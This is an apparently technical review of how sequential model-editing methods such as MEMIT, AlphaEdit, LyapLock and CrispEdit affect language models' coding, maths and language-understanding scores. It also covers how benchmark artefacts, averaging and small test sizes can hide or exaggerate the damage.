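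| Edits | What the program compares | `[0.0, 0.5]`, threshold 0.5 | `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2,000 | Each pair, with `<` | False | False |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | Each pair, with `<=` | True (wrong) | False |
| 8,000 | Each pair and each number with itself, with `<` | True (wrong) | True (wrong) |
| 10,000 | Nothing that runs | – | – |

The last column is one of the two examples in the problem's description, and the `<=` version gets it right. That version would also pass HumanEval, because none of the benchmark's seven tests for this function has an answer that depends on a pair exactly as far apart as the threshold. HumanEval+ was designed to catch errors of this kind. The problem would therefore count as solved in the official HumanEval score up to 6,000 edits and as failed from 8,000, which happens to match the point where AlphaEdit's curves drop.

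The 8,000-edit version has a different weakness. It returns `True` for any list with at least one number and any positive threshold, like a model that answers "yes" to every pair in MRPC. It would pass four of HumanEval's seven tests for this problem, which earns no credit.

The example does show that edited models can start making logical errors in programs while still writing valid syntax. Until 8,000 edits, every version is tidy Python that a reader could easily approve. The first error is a single wrong token, and a long answer gives a model many chances to make that kind of mistake.

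This example can't show how common such errors are. It is one problem out of 164, and Wang and colleagues chose it to show their method at its best. The RLSEdit model wrote a correct program at all five checkpoints, while MEMIT soon produced garbled or empty text. An unedited model might also occasionally write `<=` if it sampled its answers. And because this is the first problem of a famous public benchmark, Llama 3 may have been reproducing a solution it had seen in training. Editing could affect a model's ability to reproduce a program more or less than its ability to write a new one.

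Researchers could answer the question properly without new edits by sorting all 164 programs from each checkpoint of the same experiment as correct, subtly wrong or unusable, and publishing the counts.

### Edits to what a code model knows

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, did sort programs this way, but for a different kind of edit. They changed the API (application programming interface) that a model writes code for, meaning the names, arguments and results of the functions the code can call. Real libraries change often. Version 1.5 of pandas, a popular data-analysis library, differs from version 1.0 in 200 places, and a model trained on the old version will keep writing old calls.

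They invented their changes, so that no model could have learned them in training. There are five types:

| Change | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| New name | `tuple(iterable)` | `create_tuple(iterable)` |
| Extra optional argument | `all(iterable)` | `all(iterable, strict=False)` |
| Extra required argument | `heappush(heap, item)` | `heappush(heap, item, log)` |
| Different order | `isinstance(x, int)` | `isinstance(int, x)` |
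| Different result | `max(nums)` gives a number | `max(nums)` gives a number and its position |

Chhetri and colleagues searched for function calls in the reference solutions of three sets of programming problems, HumanEval, MBPP and the larger APPS. They found 21,430 pairs of a problem and a function used in its solution, and sampled 2,040 pairs covering 140 functions. They used 469 of these pairs to make the edits. Another 647 pairs, the generalization set, contain new problems whose reference solutions use a changed function. The remaining 924, the specificity set, contain problems whose solutions use only functions that the edit should not affect.

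The models were CodeLlama 7B, CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, all trained for programming. Each generated five programs per problem, and the researchers ran them in a version of Python with the changed functions built in. Compiles@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of the five programs passes a check of its syntax and function calls. Pass@5 is the share for which at least one passes all the unit tests.

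After a single edit, Compiles@5 on the generalization set fell from 1.00 to between 0.42 and 0.83, depending on the model and method, and Pass@5 fell from 1.00 to between 0.23 and 0.69. A model left unchanged by the edit would also lose points on this set, because it would keep calling functions that no longer work the old way, so these figures mainly measure something other than damage to programming ability. The specificity set is a better measure of side effects. On that set, Compiles@5 ranged from 0.51 to 1.00 and Pass@5 from 0.28 to 0.94.

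### A baseline that is too high

A 7-billion-parameter model can't solve every problem in these collections, so a starting Pass@5 of exactly 1.00 means that the researchers scored only problems the unedited model had already solved at least once in five attempts. Later scores therefore also show the share of these problems that the model can still solve after editing. But the baseline depends partly on luck, since the same unedited models solved only 61% to 81% of these problems on a single attempt.

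A model that solves a problem in one of every ten attempts, on average, has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of solving it at least once in five. If it does, the problem enters the set with a score of 1. In a second round of five attempts, the same model would again have a 41% chance of solving it, so Pass@5 should fall below 1.00 even without an edit.

The results for GRACE indicate how far Pass@5 can fall below 1 for reasons other than editing. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an edited model should behave almost exactly like the original on unrelated problems. Its Pass@5 on the specificity set was 0.92 for CodeLlama, 0.93 for CodeQwen and 0.83 for DeepSeek. After many successive edits, the scores were 0.92, 0.95 and 0.81. They changed little with more edits, which suggests that the edits did not cause the shortfall.

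An earlier version of the study, which used 797 problems without this selection, supports the same conclusion. In that version, Chhetri and colleagues found that GRACE changed the specificity scores of all three models by less than four points in either direction. GRACE's scores are therefore a fairer baseline than 1.00, and using them changes how the methods compare.

| Method | How it works | Generalization: Compiles@5 | Pass@5 | Specificity: Compiles@5 | Pass@5 |
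|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | External memory | 0.74–0.83 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.83–0.93 |
| A-GRACE | External memory with a trained matching step | 0.75–0.81 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.82–0.94 |
| FT-L | Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 0.76–0.82 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.80–0.92 |
| MALMEN | A second network predicts the changes | 0.71–0.79 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.61–0.68 |
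| PMET | Locate-then-edit, a variant of MEMIT | 0.49–0.74 | 0.25–0.65 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.37–0.91 |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | 0.42–0.74 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.57–0.96 | 0.36–0.75 |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 0.45–0.73 | 0.23–0.58 | 0.51–0.95 | 0.28–0.81 |

A single fine-tuning edit did almost no measurable harm to performance on unrelated programs, since its scores were only 0.01 to 0.04 below GRACE's. On the generalization set, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.01 on every model. The most likely reason is that neither edit carried over to many new problems, so the edited models mostly generated the same code as before.

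The losses from MALMEN and the locate-then-edit methods are far too large for lucky selection to explain. They also depend heavily on the model. After one MEMIT edit, specificity Pass@5 was 0.81 for CodeQwen, 0.37 for CodeLlama and 0.28 for DeepSeek. On about half of the unrelated problems that DeepSeek had solved before the edit, none of its five programs was valid Python.

### Programs that don't compile and programs that give wrong answers

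A program can fail to compile after an edit because the model didn't learn the edit or because it can no longer write the program at all. In one problem, the model must decide whether a number has an even count of ones in binary, and the edit adds a required argument to Python's `bin` function. After editing with FT-L, GRACE, A-GRACE or MALMEN, CodeLlama wrote a sensible program that used the old call, `bin(n)`, and would have been correct in ordinary Python. With MEMIT, the program began without the word `def` and had a stray bracket. With ROME, it stopped after the first line, and with PMET, it repeated one fragment a dozen times. All seven programs fail the same check, but only the last three show that the model could no longer write the function.

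Chhetri and colleagues also calculated how much of each loss came from programs that didn't compile. Let $C$ be the share of problems with a program that compiles and $Q$ the share of those that the model goes on to solve, so that the pass rate is $C \times Q$. A Shapley decomposition, which averages over the two orders in which the factors could have changed, splits the total loss into

$$\phi_C = (C_1 - C_0)\,\frac{Q_0+Q_1}{2}, \qquad \phi_Q = (Q_1 - Q_0)\,\frac{C_0+C_1}{2}$$

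After MEMIT edits to CodeLlama, the share of programs that compile ($C$) fell from 1.00 to 0.66 on the specificity set, and the pass rate fell from 1.00 to 0.37. The pass rate among programs that compile ($Q$) therefore fell from 1.00 to 0.56. Code that doesn't compile accounts for $0.34 \times 0.78$, or 0.27, of the drop in the overall pass rate (42%). Programs that compile but do the wrong thing account for $0.44 \times 0.83$, or 0.36 (58%).

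Averaged over the three models, compile failures account for between 43% (MALMEN) and 60% (fine-tuning) of failures on the generalization set, and between 6% and 40% on the specificity set. This difference is expected because an outdated call counts as a compile failure only where the function has changed. On unrelated problems, most failures are valid programs that behave incorrectly, as in the `<=` example from Llama 3.

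Some of these programs contain errors that a reader might miss. One problem asks for $a^b$ modulo 1337, with the exponent given as a list of digits. After MALMEN edited CodeQwen, the model's program handled the changed `pow` function correctly, as intended, but it used only the number of digits in the exponent, not their values. Asked for $2^3$, it would calculate $2^1$ and return 2. In another case, CodeQwen wrote a working function but named it `count_gpus_minus_10`, with one underscore too many, so the tests couldn't find it.

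After many successive edits, some models still wrote valid code, but it rarely worked. The gap was widest for CodeQwen edited with PMET, which wrote code that compiled for every unrelated problem but solved none of them. Fine-tuned CodeQwen wrote code that compiled for 99% of these problems but solved only 35%, and fine-tuned CodeLlama compiled for 93% and solved 40%. A syntax check alone would have missed these failures. None of the three models solved any problems after repeated edits with MEMIT, PMET, ROME or MALMEN. A-GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities if the matching step goes wrong. CodeQwen kept a Pass@5 of 0.95 with A-GRACE, while CodeLlama and DeepSeek failed completely.

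In the earlier version of the study, which tracked up to 287 edits, the first 10 to 20 edits accounted for more than half of the total loss.

### Passing without the edit

A program can also pass its tests without showing that the model learned anything about the changed function. In one problem, the task was to sum the odd factors of a number $n$, and the edit changed what `math.sqrt` returns. CodeQwen, edited with PMET, wrote a program that checks every number up to $n$ instead of using the square root. This is slower but correct, so the program passes.

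To measure how often edited models use or avoid a changed function, Chhetri and colleagues kept only the generalization problems in which the unedited model had called that function. After one edit, the models used the changed function correctly and passed the tests on 9% to 19% of these problems. Models edited with fine-tuning or either of the two memory methods solved at least as many by avoiding the function. On a small set of problems that cannot be solved without the function, no method's Pass@5 exceeded 0.20, while the unedited models had scored 0.40 to 0.80 with the original functions.

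*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) introduces EDAPIBench, which uses real outdated functions and makes an edit only where the model writes the outdated call. This is closer to how a developer would use editing, though it gives up some control over what the model already knew. The paper criticizes an older benchmark for comparing each program with a reference text, and scores the function call instead. Scoring the call is a sensible test of the edit, but only running the whole program shows whether the rest of it works.

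### Why these edits are a different test

A factual edit links a name to a short answer, whereas an API edit changes one step in programs that otherwise have little in common, and the surrounding code may have to change too. For example, if `max` starts to return a number and its position, `max(scores) - min(scores)` has to become `max(scores)[0] - min(scores)`, but a model that has learned the new rule as a sentence could still write the old line.

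The target of the edit is also much longer than in CounterFact, where it is usually a word or two, such as "Glasgow". Chhetri and colleagues used a whole corrected program as the target, so ROME or MEMIT had to find a value vector that made all of it likely. Such a vector may lie much further from the original, which would make the change to the weights larger. That could explain why a single MEMIT edit damaged CodeLlama so much when 50 factual ones left Llama 2 almost unharmed on MMLU and GSM8K. Comparing the sizes of the weight changes would be a simple way to check.

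The choice of layers may have contributed too. In the earlier version of their study, Chhetri and colleagues edited layer 5 with ROME and layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT and PMET. They took these layers from previous papers and did not search for the layers to edit in the code models. A poor choice could make locate-then-edit methods perform worse on code than they would with better layers.

The edits and the tests in these experiments are closely related. The specificity problems use other functions, but they are still Python problems, much as CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts name other organisations in the same city. An edit to `max` might spill over into code that uses `min` without affecting anything outside programming. Chhetri and colleagues ran no language-understanding tests, so it's unknown whether GLUE scores would have held steady while the programs failed. Their results show how fragile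 programming ability can be when the edit itself concerns programming. The RLSEdit curves are more relevant to factual edits, even without exact values.

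## What replications and very long edit sequences show

Language-understanding tests do detect a model that editing has ruined. In a June 2026 replication of AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama 3 8B kept most of its scores through 3,000 edits and had lost nearly all of them by 10,000. Between those two points, the tests gave widely different measures of the damage.

### AlphaEdit up to 10,000 edits

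Suresh and Hariharan ran the original AlphaEdit code and changed it only to fix problems with the software libraries it depends on. They edited Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 100, and tested each model after every 1,000 edits.

They added three tests to the usual six. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description of an everyday scene. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 8B, and the last column gives the calculated score for a model that always gives the same answer.

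| Test | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MRPC | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CoLA | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RTE | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| NLI | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
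| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 or 0.58 |
| HellaSwag | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.11. BoolQ peaked at 0.83 after 1,000 edits and ended at 0.08. The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits, before any of the steep declines in this table.

The tests can also reveal damage that edit scores don't show. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU score had dropped from 0.54 to 0.09 and its BoolQ score from 0.58 to 0.07. Its edit scores on CounterFact still looked successful, at 97% for efficacy and 66% for specificity.

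### Models that start near the floor

Suresh and Hariharan describe GPT-J as the most robust of the four models and GPT-2 XL as stable on several tasks. Most of this stability comes from scores that were already close to chance.

On a test with two equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets an average F1 of 0.33 (0.67 for one label and zero for the other). With four equally common labels, the average is 0.10. The paper doesn't say how it combines the F1 scores for different labels, but these values appear too often to be a coincidence. GPT-2 XL scores exactly 0.33 on XSTest at all ten checkpoints after editing begins. NLI scores also fall no lower than 0.33, which suggests that the test had two labels instead of three.

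Before editing, GPT-J scored 0.09 on HellaSwag, 0.19 on MMLU and 0.39 on CoLA, so it showed almost no ability on these tests that editing could damage. It did show clear ability on SST, where its score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 after 10,000 edits. It lost about half of its margin over always giving the same answer.

A model's BoolQ score can rise even when the model has not recovered any ability. GPT-2 XL scored 0.62 before editing, 0.14 after 1,000 and 2,000 edits, and 0.58 at every checkpoint from 5,000 onward. If 70% of the sampled questions had the answer "yes", and the F1 average was weighted by how common each label is, always answering "no" would score 0.14 and always answering "yes" would score 0.58. The model probably switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". Llama 3 8B's final score of 0.08 is lower than either, so many of its answers were probably unreadable.

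Llama 3 8B's RTE score rose as the model failed, from 0.28 before editing to 0.48 by 10,000 edits. The starting score was worse than a constant answer would get, probably because the prompt didn't suit the model. The rise lifts the six-task average, even though it isn't evidence that editing taught the model to recognize implications.

XSTest has a different problem, which is that a score of 0.33 could come from a model that refuses every request or from one that answers every request. Suresh and Hariharan are right that the edited model no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the score can't show whether it became dangerous by answering harmful requests or only useless by refusing harmless ones.

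### Good edit scores and incoherent text

The most relevant anomaly in the replication was that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits. On Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 99.3%, compared with 98.9% in the original paper, and generalization and specificity matched to within about a point. But the consistency score, which uses Wikipedia text as a reference, was 3.4 instead of 32.4.

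Suresh and Hariharan offer two explanations. Editing may have damaged the model's ability to write, or the code that generates text may be at fault. That code processes several prompts together and sets up its stored internal states using the length of the shortest prompt, which may misalign the states for longer ones.

To find out, they replaced the function with a standard one and ran each prompt separately. This seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. This suggests that editing did damage the models, but another fault in the code could also have caused the incoherent text, so they left the question open.

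Another group's results make a fault in the code more likely. In the LyapLock study, Wang and colleagues also made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, and measured a consistency of 31.9 and a fluency of 622, almost the same as in the original paper. For the unedited model, they measured a consistency of 24.2, while the replication's table gives 3.6. The edits can't have caused this gap, because the model had not been edited. One of the library changes may have broken text generation, although that wouldn't explain why the standard function failed only on edited models.

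Whatever the cause, edit scores couldn't have revealed the problem, because CounterFact efficacy only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose that after a prompt about someone's native language, a model gives "English" a probability of 0.2%, "French" 0.1%, and nearly all the rest to fragments of computer code. The edit to "English" counts as a success even though the model will almost never write either word.

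After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 94%. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. When asked for her native language, the model wrote pieces of a web address, a string of control markers and the word "Moscow".

Fluency scores can also stay high despite the same failure. GPT-J scored 622 before editing and 615 after 10,000 edits with ROME, although by then it was writing strings of unrelated words. The fluency score measures entropy, which stays high because random words rarely repeat. The consistency score did reflect the failure, falling from 29.6 to 2.9.

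A model can also fail the efficacy test and still write accurate text. Suresh and Hariharan gave an unedited Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the prompt "The capital of France is". It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.014% and "Berlin" 0.017%, so by the efficacy rule it appears not to know the capital. The same model wrote fluent and factually sound text when they let it continue from a subject's name. Its training as a chat assistant may have made it unlikely to complete a bare sentence with one word.

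### The dip at 5,000 edits

GPT-J's efficacy in the replication was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the drop could mean AlphaEdit had run out of unused directions, but leave open whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. The LyapLock study is directly comparable because it used AlphaEdit on the same models and dataset, also in batches of 100.

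| Model | Edits | Replication: efficacy | Specificity | Fluency | LyapLock study: efficacy | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2,000 | 99.8 | 75.7 | 522 | 99.8 | 76.0 | 618 |
| | 5,000 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 312 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 607 |
| | 10,000 | 97.8 | 62.2 | 533 | 89.9 | 58.8 | 348 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 569 | 99.2 | 69.3 | 622 |
| | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 324 | 97.3 | 61.6 | 606 |
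| | 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 | 534 | 72.6 | 53.0 | 421 |

The efficacy and specificity scores agree well at 2,000 edits and fairly well at 10,000, but not at 5,000, where all four models in the replication scored close to 50%.

A real recovery is also hard to reconcile with the way AlphaEdit works. AlphaEdit is designed to leave the outputs for earlier facts unchanged, so it does not repair earlier edits that failed. An efficacy of 97.8% over 10,000 facts means that at most 217 edits failed, so at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have succeeded. But those first 5,000 had scored no better than chance when they were the only edits.

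The capability scores at 5,000 edits are also too high for a ruined model. GPT-J scored 0.77 on SST, slightly more than before editing, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.86. The most likely explanation is a fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation or a separate run that went wrong. The later decline of Llama 3 8B is much more credible because other groups have observed it too.

### Three methods with level curves

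Wang and colleagues (LyapLock), Ma and colleagues (StableEdit) and *EngramEdit* all report scores that stay roughly level over long sequences.

| Method | Model | Edits covered by capability tests | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LyapLock | Llama 3 8B | 20,000 | The usual six | Level, while all older methods in the comparison were near zero by 10,000 |
| StableEdit | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30,000 | Five, without MMLU | Level, as were UltraEdit and RLEdit |
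| EngramEdit | LongCat-Flash-Lite | 5,000 | The usual six | Over 96% of the mean F1 kept, with a larger fall on MRPC |

LyapLock sets a limit $D$ on the average error that edits may cause on the preservation set. Let $L_t$ be that error after batch $t$. Each new batch minimizes the error on new and earlier edits plus $w_tL_t$, where the weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and then follows

$$w_{t+1} = \max\left(w_t + \frac{L_t}{D} - 1,\ 1\right)$$

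If the error reaches twice the limit, the weight rises from 1 to 2, and old knowledge gets more priority in the next batch. Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 60 times the error after a single edit. The method measures error against the original outputs, so it can correct drift that has already occurred.

Adding this rule to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT also improved their capability scores. This is good evidence that the growing error on the preservation set helps cause the collapse. But that set is Wikipedia text, so the limit doesn't directly cover programs or calculations. Wang and colleagues list code generation and mathematical reasoning as under-tested.

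With LyapLock, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.7% to 81.1% after 2,000 edits, 73.8% after 5,000 and 69.0% after 10,000, while the six capability scores barely moved. By then, the model had lost about half of its margin over chance on neighbouring facts. The six tests can therefore stay level while something else deteriorates. This doesn't show that code or mathematics suffered too, because neighbouring facts are the knowledge closest to the edits.

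The LyapLock study and the replication seem to disagree about AlphaEdit. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3's scores had dropped almost to zero by 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, while Suresh and Hariharan describe a gradual decline that never reaches zero. The models were probably in a similar state. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on most of these tasks, and one whose answers can't be read scores zero, so a small difference in prompts or in the rule for reading answers could produce both results.

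StableEdit has the longest capability curve. Ma and colleagues also ran it for 500,000 edits on WikiBigEdit and two million on another dataset, but they mainly reported edit scores for those runs. Some indirect evidence about mathematics comes from UltraEdit, the method that StableEdit refines. Ikram and colleagues found that UltraEdit preserved GSM8K scores after 3,000 edits, but it would be only a guess that the same holds after 30,000 edits, let alone two million.

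A method that changes nothing would also produce a level capability curve. When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization step from StableEdit and made 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, they described the result as a dramatic collapse. However, the efficacy, generalization and specificity scores were 39.13, 38.18 and 41.61, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14, 38.21 and 41.62. The edits had failed to take effect, so the model was probably as capable as before. Capability curves therefore need to appear next to edit scores. The full StableEdit method's edit scores are high enough to rule out this explanation for its level curve.

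The same study shows that the number of edits at which a method fails depends on the dataset and the model. After 20,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B Instruct still gave the new answer 86% of the time, but after 20,000 edits from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it did so 6% of the time. Mistral 7B scored zero on every dataset after 20,000 edits.

EngramEdit was tested over the shortest sequence of edits, but its design gives the best reason to expect that other skills survive. LongCat-Flash-Lite looks up a stored vector for each short sequence of words and feeds it into the rest of the network. EngramEdit changes only the vectors for sequences that end with the name of an edited subject, so the model should process a sorting function that never mentions an edited name exactly as before. Two risks remain. The lookup table is finite, so unrelated sequences can share a vector, and a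 sequence of one common word could also appear in a program. The method reduces the second risk by penalizing changes to the vectors for short or frequent sequences.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than this argument because *EngramEdit* used only 100 examples per task and did not test code or mathematics. It did test edited facts in step-by-step reasoning. On questions that combine up to four facts, the model was nearly three times as accurate as it was with the best competing method, which shows that it could still write a useful chain of reasoning, at least about facts.

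### Total collapse and partial damage

A model that gives the same answer to everything, or no readable answer, will fail almost any test on which it originally scored well above chance. A sentiment-classification test is enough to detect this, and steady scores through 30,000 edits are good evidence that it hasn't happened.

Partial damage is harder to see. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits in the replication, Llama 3 8B still had 97% of its original average over the usual six tasks, about the same share that EngramEdit kept after as many edits. But the results on individual tests varied widely. The model's XSTest score was unchanged at 0.84, its BoolQ score had fallen by almost a quarter, and its HellaSwag score was no better than it would get by always giving the same answer. Two thousand edits later, its MMLU score had fallen to 0.19.

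Mathematics may decline earlier still. In the experiment by Ikram and colleagues, the model had lost more than a third of its GSM8K score after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the replication's six-task average was still at 97% at that point. The comparison is rough, because Ikram and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and their MMLU score fell as well. Neither the replication nor the three long-sequence studies ran a mathematics or code test alongside the six tasks, so they can't show how much of either skill was left while the average stayed high. Even among language-understanding tests, the clearest early warning in the replication came from HellaSwag, which isn't one of the usual six.

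## How a wider set of tests changes which methods look safe

Sequential fine-tuning looks slightly safer than sequential LoRA on MMLU, where it retains 99% of performance after 3,000 ZsRE edits and LoRA retains 97%. The order reverses on GSM8K, where fine-tuning retains 9% and LoRA retains 91%.

### Rankings with and without mathematics

The table shows retention, calculated from the scores in Ikram and colleagues' CrispEdit experiment, with the methods ordered by MMLU. The mean and minimum cover MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The last column gives the share of edits that worked when the model wrote its own answer after a short instruction.

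| Method | MMLU kept | GSM8K kept | Mean of five tests | Lowest of five | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 100% | 103% | 99% | 95% (ARC-Challenge) | 80.5% |
| LocBF-FT | 100% | 103% | 100% | 93% (ARC-Challenge) | 69.5% |
| UltraEdit | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% (ARC-Challenge) | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 68% | 81% | 65% (IFEval) | 46.8% |
| Adam-NSCL | 100% | 54% | 74% | 43% (IFEval) | 16.6% |
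| Fine-tuning, sequential | 99% | 9% | 62% | 9% (GSM8K) | 3.6% |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 98% | 101% | 99% | 90% (ARC-Challenge) | 71.1% |
| LoRA | 98% | 97% | 99% | 97% (ARC-Challenge) | 9.1% |
| LoRA, sequential | 97% | 91% | 95% | 81% (ARC-Challenge) | 4.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 76% | 62% | 74% | 62% (GSM8K) | 70.1% |
| MEMIT | 33% | 0% | 35% | 0% (GSM8K, IFEval) | 0.1% |
| MEND | 33% | 0% | 21% | 0% (GSM8K, TruthfulQA) | 0.0% |

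The first six methods are within a point of each other on MMLU, but on GSM8K they range from 9% to 103%. Ordinary fine-tuning, sequential fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL look safe on MMLU alone, but not once GSM8K is added. UltraEdit still looks safe with both tests, and MEMIT and MEND still look severely damaging. AlphaEdit ranks below Adam-NSCL and sequential fine-tuning on MMLU but above them on GSM8K.

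More edits make the disagreement worse. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, Adam-NSCL was still within 0.3 points of CrispEdit on MMLU, but 69 points behind it on GSM8K.

### Methods that barely edit

LoRA kept at least 97% on every test, but only one edit in eleven worked. Sequential fine-tuning damaged the model for almost no gain. Its edit success was 3.6%, and the unedited model already gives the desired answer to 2.1% of the ZsRE edits.

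If a user wants at least half of the edits to work and at least 90% retention on both MMLU and GSM8K, only CrispEdit, its sequential version and LocBF-FT qualify. AlphaEdit meets the requirement for edit success but not the one for retention. If the edits must also work on questions asked without the short instruction, LocBF-FT no longer qualifies, because its edit success falls to 25.2%.

The way a paper scores edits can hide a problem, as can its choice of capability test. When the correct answer is supplied during scoring, ordinary fine-tuning and CrispEdit both get 99.1% of the edits right, and both keep nearly all of the MMLU score, so a paper that used only those two measures would have rated them as equal. Of the usual measures, only specificity suggested a problem, falling from 37.8 before editing to 22.9 with fine-tuning and 32.3 with CrispEdit.

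CrispEdit's lead may be partly due to tuning. Ikram and colleagues set $\gamma$, the share of curvature that the method protects, separately for each dataset. Their value for ZsRE, 0.7, gave the highest edit success of the seven they tried. At 0.9, their value for the other two datasets, 71.2% of the ZsRE edits worked, about level with AlphaEdit and LocBF-FT, which both ran with their original authors' settings. A fairer comparison would tune every method on one set of edits, under the same retention limit, and measure edit success on another.

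### Averages, minimums and limits

The model that MEMIT ruined has a mean retention of 35%, and guessing accounts for nearly all of it. Its scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are below the 25% expected from random choices. Its TruthfulQA score stayed near 51 because Ikram and colleagues used the MC2 version of that test, which measures the share of a model's probability that falls on true answers rather than false ones. A model that spreads its probability without regard to truth gets roughly half, and the unedited model scored barely higher than that.

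Averages also hide damage in models that still work. Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit both have a mean retention of 74%, but Adam-NSCL lost more than half of its IFEval score, while AlphaEdit kept at least 62% of its score on every test. Each added test reduces the weight of the others in the average. If a paper added GSM8K to the usual six tests and a method reduced the GSM8K score to zero without changing the others, mean retention would still be 86%.

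Pooling the questions from all tests can be even worse, because tests with more questions count for more. Sequential fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about two points in a pool of 200 GSM8K problems and the roughly 9,000 MMLU questions that Ikram and colleagues probably used.

Judging a method by its worst test avoids this dilution, but the worst of several noisy results tends to look bad by chance. If a method does no harm and each measured change has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of five changes will be about −3.5 points on average, and the lowest of ten about −4.6. All twelve methods in the table scored below the unedited model on ARC-Challenge, including those that did well on the other tests. All twelve may have done slight harm, or the unedited model may have scored high by chance on those 200 questions, which would make every method look worse.

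Setting a limit for each test before anyone sees the results is more useful because it shows which skill failed and lets users choose limits that suit them. Someone who edits a coding assistant might accept a small loss on film reviews but almost none on HumanEval. Each limit still needs an error estimate. With a limit of 90% on every test, sequential CrispEdit fails because it scored 52.0 on ARC-Challenge and needed 52.2. One more correct answer out of 200 would have made it pass.

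Limiting losses in mathematics alone would not be enough either. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit's ordinary version, the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct kept its full GSM8K score. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 48.3 to 32.8, or 68% of its original value. With UltraEdit, the same model kept 99% of its IFEval score, but only 11% of the edits worked. Ikram and colleagues say CrispEdit retains base capabilities on Qwen, which is true for mathematics but not for instruction following.

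### Telling a real loss from noise

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores are imprecise. For a test with $n$ problems and a score of $s$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{164}} \approx 0.038$$

for a score of 60%. That is nearly 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%. Even this may be too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that such intervals are usually too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

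Suppose a model solves 98 of the 164 problems before editing and 88 afterward. If the two scores are treated as separate measurements, the 6-point drop has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. But both versions attempted the same problems, and most of the noise comes from which problems are in the test. A paired comparison removes that noise by using only the problems whose result changed.

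Let $b$ be the number of problems that the model lost and $c$ the number it gained. If editing did no net harm, losses and gains should be about equally common. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal. With 12 lost and 2 gained,

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(12-2)^2}{12+2} \approx 7.1$$

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this is good evidence of a loss. If the model had lost 30 problems and gained 20, the two scores would be the same as before, but the statistic would be only 2.0. Readers can tell these cases apart only if authors publish which problems each version of the model solved.

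For small counts, an exact calculation is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, treat each changed answer as a coin toss and ask how often a fair coin would produce at least this many losses. For 12 or more losses in 14 changes, the probability is 0.6%. They developed the test for compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory, but it doesn't depend on how the model changed. They also published a script for the evaluation software that Ikram and colleagues used.

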